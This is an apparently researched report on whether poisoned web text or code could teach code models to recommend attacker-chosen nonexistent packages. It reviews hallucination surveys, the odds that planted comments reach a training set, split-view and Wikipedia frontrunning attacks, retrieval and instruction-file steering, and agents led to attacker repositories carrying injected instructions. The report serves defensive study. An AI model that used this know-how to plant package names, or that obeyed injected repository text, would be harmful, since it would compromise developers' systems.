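# Poisoning training data to make code models recommend chosen nonexistent packages: feasibility, cost and detection

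## What package hallucination and training-data poisoning are

Package hallucination is an error in which a language model refers to a software package that does not exist. A package is a unit of reusable software that a developer installs by name from a registry, a public index such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Some people exploit the error by registering the nonexistent name, a practice called slopsquatting, so that anyone who follows the model's advice installs their code. Data poisoning is an older subject, in which an attacker places text in a model's training data to change what the model does. This report is about whether an attacker could combine the two by planting text on the web that later teaches a code model to recommend a package name of the attacker's choosing.

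Code models hallucinate package names even without an attacker. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions by five recent models were hallucinations. Planting package names by poisoning training data is more speculative, and the evidence about it is fragmentary.

### Installing a package by name

Developers install a library by typing its name after a command, such as `pip install` for Python or `npm install` for JavaScript. The package manager, the program that runs the command, looks up the name in the registry, then downloads and installs whatever files someone uploaded under it. The package is now a dependency of the developer's program. Nothing in this process checks that the uploaded code is what the developer had in mind, and a malicious package can run its code as soon as it installs.

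PyPI and npm give an unclaimed package name to the first person who uploads a package under it. Anyone with an email address can upload at no cost, and according to Churilov neither registry reviews a first upload. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, likewise describe uploads as anonymous and without rigorous oversight. The registries have naming rules and remove malware when someone finds it, but by then the package has been available for a while.

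Coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running commands, increasingly install packages themselves. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, point out that these agents already choose libraries, write import statements, edit the files that list a project's dependencies and suggest installation commands. When an agent also runs the installation command, no person has the chance to notice an unfamiliar package name and stop. The attacker's code can then run inside the agent's environment, and *PackMonitor* (2026) lists data theft, unauthorised network access and the compromise of further systems among the consequences.

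Two details complicate the definition of a hallucinated package. First, the name in a Python import statement can differ from the name used to install the package. For example, `import sklearn` loads a package that is installed as scikit-learn. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of supposed hallucinations because the models had written correct imports. Second, a name counts as hallucinated if it was not in the registry when the model generated it, even if someone registers it the following week. If a model generates the name again after that, the package exists and may be malicious.

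### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting

Attackers exploited wrong package names long before models wrote code. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two characters away from a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, works even when the user types the name correctly. Companies keep internal packages on private registries. An attacker who learns an internal package's name uploads a package with the same name to the public registry, and some package managers, depending on their configuration, fetch the public one.

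In slopsquatting, the wrong package name comes from a model. The developer types exactly what the assistant wrote, so careful typing is no protection, and the name need not resemble any real package. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025) explains that the word combines "AI slop" and "typosquatting". Seth Larson, developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined it in April 2025, according to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package management, gave an early definition and credited Larson with the name; Willison (2025) quoted the definition on his weblog on 12 April. Models were inventing package names before the word existed, and Spracklen and colleagues first published their measurements of this in June 2024.

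The obvious defence is to look every suggested name up in the registry and reject those it does not hold. This works only until the attacker registers the name. After that the lookup succeeds and the installation goes through, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call it a misconception that a list of existing packages can fully prevent the attack. Registering a hallucinated name so that a registry-based defence counts it as valid has a name of its own, oracle poisoning. (The "oracle" is the registry. The term does not imply that anyone has touched the training data of the model that suggested the name.)

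### How models learn, and how poison gets in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text too large for anyone to read in full, much of it scraped from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is the phase after pretraining that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example conversations and continues with methods that train the model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Outside companies and hobbyists also fine-tune finished models, often on datasets that strangers have published.

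An attacker could target any of these stages. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks but is harder to get, since companies often check that data by hand, whereas nobody can verify a pretraining set of trillions of tokens. Pretraining is the relevant stage here because web text enters mainly through it. The usual measure of the amount of poison is the poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

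The literature uses *poisoning* loosely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker supplies only data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Someone who writes text on web pages can do only data poisoning. The review uses *persistence* for how well an effect survives new conditions, such as further training on clean data. This matters for a web attacker because every commercial assistant goes through post-training.

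### Why a secret trigger is of little use here

Many poisoning experiments install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, often a rare string of characters. Backdoors suit an attacker who can get the trigger into the input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher who puts the string into its own web pages so that any model that retrieves them produces gibberish.

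An attacker who wants strangers to install a package has no such access, because the victims write their own prompts and will not type an odd string that the attacker made up. The attack therefore needs either an untriggered bias, meaning a learned preference that appears on ordinary prompts, or a trigger that ordinary programming requests already contain.

Researchers have studied poisoning both with and without a trigger, though mostly for goals other than package names. Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoors and one attack without a trigger, which they call belief manipulation. It makes the model prefer one product over another, or assert a false fact, for every user who asks. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes an attack by Cotroneo and colleagues, also without a trigger, that replaces safe code in the training data with vulnerable code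 that does the same job. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is the formatting of the code in the prompt, which programmers supply without thinking about it, and the model then produces code with one of five known classes of security flaw.

A bias and a backdoor can be hard to distinguish here. If a model recommends one particular package whenever someone asks about parsing dates, one could call this a bias about date parsing or a backdoor whose trigger is the topic. Fendley and colleagues allow for triggers that are concepts instead of fixed strings. The label matters less than whether ordinary requests trigger the behaviour.

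Results for rare-string backdoors do not automatically apply to an untriggered bias, which appears in answers to ordinary questions. The much-cited figure of 250 poisoned documents concerns a backdoor whose secret string appears in no clean document, so the model learns about the string only from the poison. For an ordinary question about dates, the planted text has to compete with the many pages in the training set that recommend real packages. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Thought-Transfer* that similar competition explains why their poisoned models took up a false scientific concept less readily than a product recommendation. An untriggered bias is also easier to notice, since anyone who asks the right everyday question will see it.

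### The chain of conditions

Suppose the attacker's chosen name is `no such parser`, an imaginary Python package for reading dates. PyPI does not allow spaces in package names, so nobody can register it as written. The attack succeeds only if all of the following happen.

1. The attacker places text that mentions `no such parser` on the public web.
2. A crawler, the software that collects pages for training sets, copies the page, and the passage survives the conversion to plain text.
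3. The model developer's filters, which discard duplicates, spam and low-quality pages, keep it.
4. The model learns to connect date parsing with `no such parser`.
5. Post-training does not erase the connection.
6. Someone asks an ordinary question about reading dates, and the model reproduces the name exactly. A plural "s" at the end would make it a different package.
7. The attacker holds the name in the registry and no one else does. A rival, a researcher or the registry itself could get there first.
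8. A developer or a coding agent installs the package.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, give the stretch from placement to filtering a formula. Their inclusion probability is the chance that a piece of text which an attacker tries to place on a web page ends up in the final training set:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

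*Injectable* means that the attacker can get text onto the page, and *captured* means that the text remains after crawling and extraction. All three factors depend on the attacker's route and the developer's data pipeline.

The later conditions in the list behave differently, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied with the earlier ones. The inclusion probability applies to each page separately, so an attacker can make up for a low probability with more attempts. Learning depends on how many copies arrive and how much other text surrounds them. Registration happens only once, and if somebody else holds `no such parser`, the attacker gains nothing from the earlier successes.

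Ordinary slopsquatting doesn't require most of this. In Churilov's account, the attacker queries one or more models, registers the nonexistent package names they produce, and waits for a developer to ask a similar question, get the same name and install the package. Such a name is an invented name, because the model produced it without anyone planting it. In poisoning, the attacker chooses the name, and it becomes a planted name once a model suggests it because of text in its training data. To choose the name, however, the attacker has to rely on the first five conditions, and controls none of them beyond the initial placement. Anyone who thinks poisoning is a likely threat has to explain why an attacker would bother when models already produce usable names without it. One possible answer is that defenders can also query the models and find the invented names before anyone exploits them.

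An attacker can also choose the name without touching the training data. Run-time steering changes a model's suggestion through documents or instructions that it reads while working, and leaves its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. *ImportSnare* (2025) did this with documents that a code model retrieves before it answers, and Liu and colleagues did it with reusable instruction files for coding agents. Their results show that a model can be led to an attacker's package, but they are not evidence that web text can teach a model the name during training.

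### Which links have been tested

Graf and colleagues simulated placement, crawling and filtering. They replaced comments in stored copies of real web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through publicly available extraction and filtering tools. They posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming users or systems.

Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether models learn from poisoned data and whether the effect survives post-training. Both groups pretrained models from scratch on data with a known poison rate, then trained them further. In the tests without a trigger, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, one favouring the attacker's side and one favouring the alternative. Graf and colleagues' models came to favour the chosen companies, though less so after fine-tuning. However, both companies in each pair were real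 and familiar, and giving a prepared answer a higher probability is quite different from generating an unfamiliar package name in response to an open question.

Chaudhari and colleagues came closest to that. They altered 200 of 20,000 fine-tuning examples, all on programming tasks other than web scraping, and the resulting model imported an unverified library of their choice in 98% of ordinary requests for web-scraping code. This is good evidence that a model can learn a chosen name and reproduce it exactly without a secret trigger. But the poisoned examples went straight into fine-tuning without passing through a crawler or web filter, and they made up 1% of the data, ten times the rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used in pretraining. The experiment also tested only the generated code, not registration or installation of a package.

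On those last two conditions, Churilov has tracked what happens to invented package names in the registries. This gives evidence about attackers' habits, but none of the names were planted.

Searches of the preprint literature found no test of the whole chain, from web page to installed package, though one may exist that is unpublished or described only by a news outlet or company blog. Such tests are hard to run, which explains the gap. *PermaFrost-Attack* (2026) calls the direct study of poisoning at pretraining scale "effectively infeasible" because modern training pipelines are too large and too opaque, and uses fine-tuning as a stand-in. That is too strong for small models, since Zhang and colleagues pretrained several with up to 7 billion parameters, but it is fair for the commercial models that most developers use. A live test on a commercial model would mean putting misleading text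 on public websites and waiting for the company's next training run, and an outsider could not check whether the text was included.

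## What models invent without known poisoning

Models already invent package names without known poisoning, and how many they invent partly determines whether planting one is worth an attacker's effort. Researchers count the invented names by sending models thousands of programming requests and checking the packages in the answers against the registry.

### How often it happens

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues carried out the first systematic survey in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They gave 16 models requests for Python or JavaScript code and collected 576,000 code samples. Half the requests were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were tasks a language model had written from descriptions of popular packages. Code alone often doesn't show which packages a program needs, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages its code required and to suggest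 packages for the original task. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. For Python requests, rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B. Every model had a higher rate on questions and packages that had become popular within the past year, which fits the idea that models invent names when they have little relevant training data.

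Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of Churilov's paper, dated November 2026, rechecks the package names against the live registries and replaces all earlier figures. It reports two rates, and the models rank differently on each.

| Model | Nonexistent share of package mentions | Share of answers with a nonexistent package | Refusals |
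|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The rate per mention is the share of the packages a model names that don't exist. The rate per generation is the share of all answers, including refusals, that name at least one nonexistent package. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per generation, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers only the rate per generation. Excluding refusals would raise GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation from 2.15% to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five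 models. Its answers also name fewer packages than Gemini's, so each has fewer chances to include a nonexistent one.

The rate per generation is closer to what a user encounters, but comparisons with 2024 should use the rate per mention. On that basis, Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, with the open DeepSeek model no longer an outlier.

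That comparison is only rough. GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% covers only Python, where all five newer models did worse, at 4.38 to 5.95%. On JavaScript all five did better, at 1.67 to 2.93% against GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%. The two surveys also collected names differently. Under 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's Python packages came from installation commands in its answers, and the rest came from lists it wrote on request, whereas Churilov took names from the installation commands and import statements in the answers themselves. Asking a model for a list could raise or lower its rate of invented names. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and Churilov notes that the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates.

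Churilov presents the higher rate for Python as a reversal of the 2024 pattern, though *Importing Phantoms* (2025) had already found a higher average rate for Python than for JavaScript across 11 models.

### Smaller models, other prompts and Rust

The models that invent packages at low rates are large and recent. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, on average, 24.7% of Python package mentions by eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, referred to nonexistent packages. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 did not exist.

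Hallucination rates depend as much on the prompts as on the model. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own machine and found rates of 0 to 10% on routine requests but 40 to 73% on requests written to bait the model into inventing a package. The difference was smaller for Churilov's five models, which together got 2.28% of package mentions wrong on the older Stack Overflow questions and 5.44% on tasks written from descriptions of recently popular packages. Nobody knows how closely any of these prompt sets resembles what developers ask.

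Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, carried out a similar survey for Rust, a systems programming language whose packages are called crates. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22.23% of their 48,494 crate references were to crates that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, which was more than three times its rate in Churilov's survey.

Most of that gap probably comes from what the Rust study counted, which was confusion about names more than exposure to an attack. In 45.47% of the hallucinations, the model had treated a module of Rust's standard library as a separate crate. Five of the ten most common names also look like ordinary Rust types with a stray letter in front, which suggests a parsing error. And naming a crate in Rust source code doesn't install it, because the developer must also declare the crate in a separate file.

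On Rust, larger models did no better than smaller ones. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all scored between 18.78% and 21.62%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Rust for extra parameters to help.

### Repetition

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again for someone else. Spracklen and colleagues tested this with four of their models by taking 500 prompts that had already led to a nonexistent Python package and running each one ten more times. They found that 58% of the names appeared more than once, including 43% that appeared in all ten runs, while 39% never came back.

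The 43% figure covers only prompts that had already produced a nonexistent name, so it is not the chance that an arbitrary request yields a stable one. It does show that many invented names are more than accidents of the partly random way models choose each token. When the researchers restricted the models to more probable tokens, the hallucination rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. It would probably have fallen if false names came mainly from unlucky choices of improbable tokens. For many requests, the nonexistent package therefore seems to be the model's most probable answer.

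A model that recommends the same nonexistent package every time could have learned the name from planted text, but models also repeat nonexistent names without any known poisoning, so repetition alone is not evidence of poisoning. It is unclear whether newer models repeat names as often, because Churilov collected only one answer per prompt.

### Resemblance to real packages

If invented names were mostly misspellings of real ones, attackers could guess them without querying a model, as typosquatters do. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each invented Python name into the closest real one (the Levenshtein distance).

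Only 13.4% of the names were one or two edits from a real package, while 37.9% were three to five edits away and 48.6% were six or more. Few of the names came from real packages elsewhere, with 0.17% matching packages deleted from PyPI and 8.7% matching JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python.

The pattern seems different in Rust. Excluding confusions with standard-library modules, Zheng and colleagues found that 86.48% of hallucinated names were within five edits of a real crate's name, and 40.78% were within two. About a third differed from the real name by a missing hyphen.

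These distances can mislead, because a large registry contains a close match for almost any short string. By 2026 PyPI held about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million. Churilov found that a threshold of two edits matched 81 of the 104 names that all five models invented, so he switched to one edit, which matched 54. Some of those 54 matches may also be due to chance.

### Names that several models share

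A name that only one model invents can reach only that model's users. To see how far the models' inventions coincide, Churilov compared each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number of distinct names on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 0 if two models share no nonexistent names and 1 if their lists are identical. The mean over the ten pairs was 0.219. If two lists were the same length, that score would mean about 36% of the names on each list also appeared on the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 0.342, sharing 344 of the 1,005 distinct names across both lists.

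All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Registry rules keep outsiders from registering some of them. For example, four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to the organisation behind the Ember web framework.

The 104 names make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct nonexistent names in the survey, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times that a model named a nonexistent package. A small group of invented names therefore comes up often, while most of the others are rare.

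In 2024, by contrast, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct nonexistent Python names each came from only one model. Models may have converged since then, but this contrast doesn't establish that. The 81% counts every distinct name once, however rare, so rare names dominate it, and models could already have shared a small set of names in 2024. Churilov doesn't report how many names came from only one model, so the two results can't be compared directly. The Rust study does report this, and its figure is close to the 2024 one. Excluding standard-library confusions, 74.58% of its nonexistent names each came from only one model.

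Churilov proposes two explanations for the common core. One is that the models learned from the same public text. Tutorials, forum posts and documentation sometimes call a package by an informal name or by its import name. Developers of different models scrape much of the same web, so their models could all pick up the same mistake. The other explanation is that models overextend naming conventions. Ember's modules have names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm package names, but Ember ships these modules inside its main package, so there is nothing separate to install. A model that has learned the usual naming pattern could produce a command to install `@ember/service` without ever having read one.

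The two explanations have different implications for poisoning. If shared text is the cause, web authors have accidentally done to five models from four companies what an attacker would try to do deliberately. That would be the best available evidence that scraped text can teach commercial models a nonexistent package name. If overextended conventions are the cause, the names may never have appeared in the training data, and their spread across models isn't evidence about whether planting works. Churilov tested neither explanation. The 54 names that differ from a registered package by one edit fit both, since either a web author or a model could have made the error.

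Even if the shared text turns out to be responsible, an attacker might not be able to match the effect. An error that many people make independently may appear on far more pages, and over a longer time, than one person could manage.

### Invented repositories and skills

Models also invent names outside the package registries. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) studied this for GitHub repositories and for skills, which are add-on instructions that users install for AI agents. The team, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit, called the resulting attack "adversarial HalluSquatting".

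A GitHub address includes the owner's account name, but users usually remember only the project name. When someone asks a coding assistant to download a repository by its project name, the model often has to supply the owner. In one study, models invented an owner for 92% of the recent, fast-rising repositories tested. An attacker can find the most likely wrong address by querying models and, in some cases, register it. The attacker starts from a project that is already popular, so many people are likely to make the request.

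The researchers then tested whether agents would follow the wrong address. Six coding assistants, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, downloaded a repository the researchers controlled in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the assistant. The repository contained text meant to make the assistant run code or misuse its tools, and the whole sequence succeeded in 20 to 65% of attempts. With skills, the success rate was 40 to 100%, but each test had only ten attempts.

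This is stronger evidence about consequences than a package survey can provide, because the agents acted on the names they had invented. But the rates don't apply to packages. Guessing who owns a new project is harder than recalling an established library, and Spira and colleagues chose projects for which wrong guesses were likely to matter. They also planted nothing in training data, and the models invented the wrong addresses themselves.

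### Why a planted name could escape a survey

Neither of the large package surveys checked its models for poisoning. Spracklen and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot alter the models, and Churilov assumed that nobody had compromised the companies that make them. Those assumptions suit a study of ordinary slopsquatting, but they mean that some of the names in these surveys could in principle have been planted, although nothing in the results suggests it.

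The surveys have a bigger limitation, because they count only names that are missing from the registry. If an attacker had planted a name and registered it before the survey, the model's suggestion would count as a real package. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that their lists of valid packages could already have contained malicious ones registered under hallucinated names, so they treat their rates as lower bounds. Churilov dropped 161 candidate names because the packages had existed before the model mentioned them. That is correct for measuring hallucination, and most of those packages are presumably harmless, but a package's registration date doesn't show how the model learned its name.

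Even an unregistered planted name would barely change a model's overall rate of nonexistent packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 named packages roughly 30,000 times in Churilov's survey. If 50 of those mentions had been of one planted package, the model's rate would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Fifty is a high estimate, because the prompts cover thousands of programming tasks and a name planted for one narrow task would come up only in the few prompts about it.

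The rates also don't show why a model produced a particular nonexistent name. It may have learned too little about the topic, applied a naming pattern too widely, or been trained on text containing the wrong name, put there carelessly or maliciously. Spracklen and colleagues call the causes an open question. Their survey and Churilov's both used the models' answers, but tracing a name to its source would also require access to the training data.

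## Simulations of whether planted web text reaches a training set

Text on a web page can influence a model only if it reaches the training set, and most web text never does. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that planted text would reach one, in an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They looked only at text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites and followed it through one data pipeline, the public software used to build the Dolma 3 dataset. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 language models on that dataset.

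### From comment section to training set

The inclusion probability is the product of three probabilities: that text can be injected, that it is captured, and that it survives filtering. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 web pages for traces of common commenting systems and found them on 3.4%. The pages came from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a free web archive that supplies about 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3.

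For the second factor, they planted short question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, in stored pages. The pairs survived conversion to plain text, which discards menus and other clutter, in 71.9% of cases.

The third factor combines three filters. Simple rules drop pages that are, for example, very short, repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps only English pages. A classifier scores the quality of the text, and the score a page needs to pass depends on its topic.

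| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Together the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the whole calculation is

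$$P(\text{include}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%, about one crawled page in 750. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, apparently a looser rounding.

Most of the loss in filtering has little to do with the planted text, because the filters discard most of the web anyway. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the simple rules and the language filter cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, or about 15%. In the simulation, 11.6% of pages with planted comments passed the same two stages, only a slightly lower share. Of the pages that kept their original comments, 7.2% passed all three filters, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

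They also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the text did not survive significantly more often. This makes sense if the filters evaluate each page as a whole, since a comment of some forty words changes the page very little. These filters are a poor defence against poisoning because they remove planted text about as often as they remove the harmless page around it.

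### How to read the 0.13%

The figure is an average over all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. For a page with comments, the chance is about 4%. Graf and colleagues use the lower figure to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to try, so they assume the attacker picks pages without checking whether they have comments.

Other parts of the estimate err in the opposite direction. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accept posts without an account. If the attacker uses only those, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. The appendix count also conflicts with the main text, which describes a sample of 181,857 pages from 200 archive files, while the appendix has twice as many pages with comments alone, from 100 files. Until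 someone reconciles them, the 3.4% is best treated as approximate.

Even an open form may not publish what a visitor submits, because site owners can hold comments for approval or block automated posting on the server. A stored copy of the page doesn't show whether they do, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their estimate too high. Common Crawl had also already collected every page in the sample, so the calculation leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits a page, or visits before the comment appears.

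Graf and colleagues conclude that comments could affect more of the training data than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Their 0.13% figure for comments is a share of pages before filtering, while the Wikipedia figure is a share of the documents left afterwards. Using the same base for both would favour their argument, because filtering shrinks the total and so raises the share of any page that survives. The bigger problem is that an attacker would reach 0.13% only by posting on every page in the crawl that has comments. The comparison shows how much of the training set is exposed to comments, which is far more than any one attacker is likely to change.

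These findings apply to one open pipeline. Most developers use assistants trained by large AI companies, and Graf and colleagues note that those companies' crawlers may differ in what they collect, how often and how they filter it.

### Advertisements and rewriting

The same analysis ruled out programmatic advertising, another way of getting text onto other people's pages. An automated auction decides which advertisement fills each slot, and the site owner does not approve each one. Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, but these advertisements load only when a script runs in the visitor's browser. Graf and colleagues examined about 1.06 million advertising slots in the archive and found that some 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

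They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts as a browser does. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% held the advertisement in a separate frame that browsers seal off from the surrounding page, so the page's own text did not include the advertisement's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's automatic topic links and stray program code rather than anything an advertiser had written. Graf and colleagues did not examine sponsored articles or advertisements that a publisher places by hand.

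Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose and train on the result, a step that the 0.13% does not include. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by planting four kinds of text in documents that had passed every filter and asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Where the poison paired harmful advice with a secret trigger, the advice survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%.

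A recommendation to use `no such parser` for reading dates is a claim in ordinary prose, which rewriting tends to preserve. But the package name, like the triggers, is an unfamiliar string that has to survive unchanged. A rewriting model might copy it, as it would a surname, or replace it with the name of a real package. The experiment included no package names, so the two-thirds survival rate for claims may not apply to them.

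### Earlier attacks on known sources

HALFLIFE uses probabilities because the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that avoid this uncertainty because they target sources that dataset builders were already known to use.

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses. Many image datasets contain only addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterward. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of about 400 million.

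The researchers bought several expired domains, served no images from them, and counted the requests. In six months they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have altered. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already done this and found none. The attack gives the buyer control over images but not their captions, so it can't plant a package name in text.

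The second attack, frontrunning, does involve text. Datasets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot copies an article before the revert, it keeps the vandalised version permanently. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, Carlini and colleagues could use past edits to estimate how often a well-timed change would get in. They estimated that it would do so for 6.5% of articles in English and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied.

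They made no edits themselves, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Malicious edits to 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues cite Wikipedia's small share as a reason to study the wider web.

Dataset maintainers made some changes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Six of the ten image datasets in the study now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, though, and the check rejects those images too. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so requiring a match would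 exclude two-thirds of the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order, or hold back each snapshot until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Hashes would not stop planted comments, because they detect changes made between collection and download, and a planted comment is already on the page when the crawler collects it.

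### How developers build code datasets

Code models also train on large collections of source code, where import statements and dependency lists name packages directly. The best-documented open collection is The Stack. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), The Stack's first version contained only GitHub repositories whose licences permit redistribution, while the second drew mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. The second version also added GitHub issues and pull requests, where users report bugs and propose changes.

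The newest version, *The Stack v3* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, comes from a direct crawl of GitHub that ended in August 2025. The crawler took one snapshot of each of 224 million repositories and listed 43.9 billion files. For 28.3 billion of these, the dataset records little more than the file's location, because the file was too large, not text or of an unrecognised type.

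Hugging Face then processed the rest in several steps to produce a training set:

- Software detects each file's licence. Files under restrictive licences drop out, while files with no licence stay in.
- A method called MinHash reduces each file to a short signature, from which one can estimate how much text two files share. Files that share most of their text form a group, and the training set keeps one file from each group, preferably from the repository that the most GitHub users have marked with a star.
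- Quality filters drop files that look machine-generated, contain large blocks of encoded data or have very little readable text.
- Another model finds email addresses, passwords and similar personal information and replaces them with placeholders.

*UltraData-Code* (2026) describes steps much like these as standard practice, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) adds a minimum number of stars for the repositories its team crawled. These steps check a file's licence, originality and form. None of the steps Hugging Face documents looks up imported packages in a registry, and the company warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

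Removing near-duplicates limits the crude tactic of planting many copies of the same file, since it reduces them to one. However, some newer datasets include every past version of a file, and removing near-duplicates from these can work against a clean-up by keeping an older version. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran BigCode's script for removing near-duplicates on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. BigCode is the group behind the first two versions of The Stack. The script kept the current version of only 40 to 52% of files and an older version of the rest, because it takes whichever version comes first in its input and ignores dates. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised the share to 94%.

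Chopra was studying stale code and leaked benchmark answers, but the finding also applies to poisoning. If a project's maintainers discover a planted package name and delete it, a dataset built from the project's history may still contain it. A dataset built from snapshots has a milder form of this problem because, as with Wikipedia, a correction helps only if it comes before the snapshot. Chopra cites earlier research showing that 17% of the files in the second version of The Stack have a newer version in their repository.

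Software bugs can also affect which files enter a training set. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the latest release, mentions that a bug made the second version of The Stack discard more files than intended.

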